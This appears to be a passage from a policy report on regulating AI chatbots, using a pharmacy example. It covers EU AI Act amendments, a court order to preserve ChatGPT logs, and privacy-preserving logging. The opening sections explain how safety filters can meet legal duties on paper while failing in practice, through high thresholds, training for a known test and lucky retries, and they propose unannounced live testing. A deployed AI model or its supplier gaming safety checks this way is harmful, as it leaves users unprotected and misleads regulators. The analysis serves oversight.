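A duty to install a filter is the easiest duty to inspect, but the pharmacy could comply by buying the cheapest classifier, setting its threshold so high that it flags almost nothing, and never updating it. An inspector would still find a working filter and proof of purchase. This could happen without any dishonesty, because a manager who hears only about wrongly blocked questions may raise the threshold a little each month.

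Requiring filters to reach a measured result may not solve this, because a supplier can train its filter for the test. Suppose the law requires a filter to catch at least 90% of the dangerous messages in an official test while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the safe ones. The test contains 800 dangerous messages with familiar phrasing and 200 with unfamiliar phrasing. A filter that catches 99% of the familiar ones and 55% of the others catches 90.2% overall, which meets the 90% requirement. But if four in five dangerous messages from real customers have unfamiliar phrasing, the same filter will catch only about 64% of the dangerous messages those customers send.

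Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. A filter that catches 88% of dangerous messages on average has a 44% chance of catching at least 45 out of 50. A supplier allowed four attempts, each with new messages, has about a 90% chance of passing at least once.

Companies have cheated on measured results before. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. If a duty were based on reported incidents instead, the pharmacy could meet it by hiding the complaints form.

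Regulators can make both kinds of duty harder to evade by testing the live service without warning, as restaurant inspectors do. An inspector could pose as a customer and send the pharmacy's chatbot 500 messages a year, some dangerous and some harmless. The company couldn't train for messages it had never seen, and the inspector would see immediately if a threshold was set too high. Regulators would need inspectors who understand the business and a new set of messages every year.

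The EU has already had trouble with an activity-based duty. Since February 2025, the AI Act has required companies to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Nine months later, European Commission staff concluded that this duty wasn't achieving its objective and was causing serious concern among companies. In the survey of early volunteers, 54% said that uncertainty about the duty had cost them extra money, although they were already training their staff. The Commission proposed that governments encourage such training instead. The evidence it cites is companies' complaints about cost and uncertainty, not tests of what employees had learned.

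Companies make the same complaint about the Act as a whole. The German AI association KIBV (2026) quotes a mid-sized firm as saying it spent "enormous resources" on compliance without "generating real value for the product". But a rule can protect a rejected job applicant without making the software more valuable to the employer who buys it. To find out whether a rule works, researchers would have to compare harm before and after it took effect.

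### Whether Brussels has fixed the AI Act

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 amendment more "cosmetic than real" and says it only gives Brussels more time.

The Commission had already defended a limited amendment. Its staff reported that companies, citizens and other groups had asked for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul, so that everyone could rely on the rules. Consumer groups and trade unions feared that changes would weaken protection. The Commission thought many difficulties came from uncertainty about what the rules meant, which guidance could fix without new legislation.

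The Commission's own estimates partly support Raposo. It expected its proposal to save €297 million to €433 million a year. About €223 million of this would come from dropping the staff training duty, and €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules until standards were ready. Simpler documentation for high-risk systems would save only €2.5 million. The Commission did not estimate savings from some other changes, such as simpler quality management for about 7,000 small and medium-sized companies.

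The final amendment did make some substantive changes, though. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the old wording risked classing products as high-risk without good reason. Companies whose products no longer count as high-risk are exempt from the high-risk duties. A delay can also make a real difference if companies use it to comply with finished standards instead of guessing. The one standard that the European Parliament lists as published covers quality management, the largest fixed cost in CEPS's estimate.

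### When a court wants the logs

Logs kept to protect customers can also put their privacy at risk. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers believed that deleted conversations might show people using ChatGPT to get round their paywalls. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but the order made it keep them, including those of people who had nothing to do with the case.

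OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users, but a higher judge upheld it. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

No safety law required this, but any record a company keeps for safety can become evidence in an unrelated dispute. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot how many sleeping tablets would be too many, then deletes the conversation, could reasonably think it is gone. Removing her name from the record might not protect her if she also mentioned her town and employer.

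The order didn't cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers whose agreements with OpenAI prevented it from storing their data at all. A court can make a company keep records it had promised to delete, but neither a court nor a patient who wants to prove what a chatbot told her can recover a record that was never made.

### Keeping less and protecting it better

Companies can limit the damage by deleting records sooner. Suppose the pharmacy has 10,000 conversations a month. It would hold 60,000 at any time if it deleted them after six months, and 240,000 if it deleted them after two years. If 80% of complaints arrive within six months and 98% within two years, the longer period would help with another 18% of complaints but expose four times as many conversations to a thief or a court. When a customer complains, the pharmacy can keep that customer's records and continue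 to delete everyone else's on schedule.

Access controls reduce the risk from curious or dishonest employees. At the highest level of the new US rules for federal logs, agencies encrypt their logs, give staff access only when they need it, and regularly review who has permission. Two people must approve the disposal of old logs. The pharmacy could similarly require both a pharmacist and a manager to approve before anyone opens a stored conversation, and log each access. These controls don't help against a court order, because the pharmacy can still read its own records.

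The pharmacy could also log events without the full text. The basic federal requirements largely work this way, covering who used a system, what they opened, changed or deleted, and whether anyone's permissions changed. For a chatbot, an event log might record the time, an account code, the model version, the classifier's score and whether the filter blocked the answer. The pharmacy could use this log to discover that a model update had doubled the number of warnings, but not to find out what dose the chatbot had recommended.

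A digital fingerprint can fill part of this gap. When a conversation ends, the software calculates a short code from the text and a long random number. The pharmacy keeps only the code, while the customer gets a copy of the conversation and the random number. If she later complains, anyone can repeat the calculation on her copy, and a matching code proves that she hasn't changed a word. Without the random number, a thief can't test guesses such as "How many tablets are too many?" against the stored codes.

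| What the pharmacy keeps | What it can prove later | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | Exactly what the chatbot said | Customers' medical details |
| Events only | When the chatbot answered, which version it was and whether the filter reacted | Which accounts set off warnings |
| Events and fingerprints | Also whether a customer's saved copy is genuine | Which accounts set off warnings |

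The fingerprint is useless if the customer loses her copy, or dies and her family can't find it. Events can also be sensitive, since a list of accounts that triggered self-harm warnings is close to a medical record.

Some deployers may want to keep the full text of a conversation only when the classifier flags it. This protects most customers' privacy, but it loses the evidence when the classifier fails. If the classifier misses 20% of dangerous answers, the pharmacy would have no text of those answers, which are the ones most likely to reach a customer and hurt somebody. The pharmacy could instead keep every conversation for 90 days, and after that only the flagged ones and the event log. This would give customers some time to complain without building up years of private medical information.
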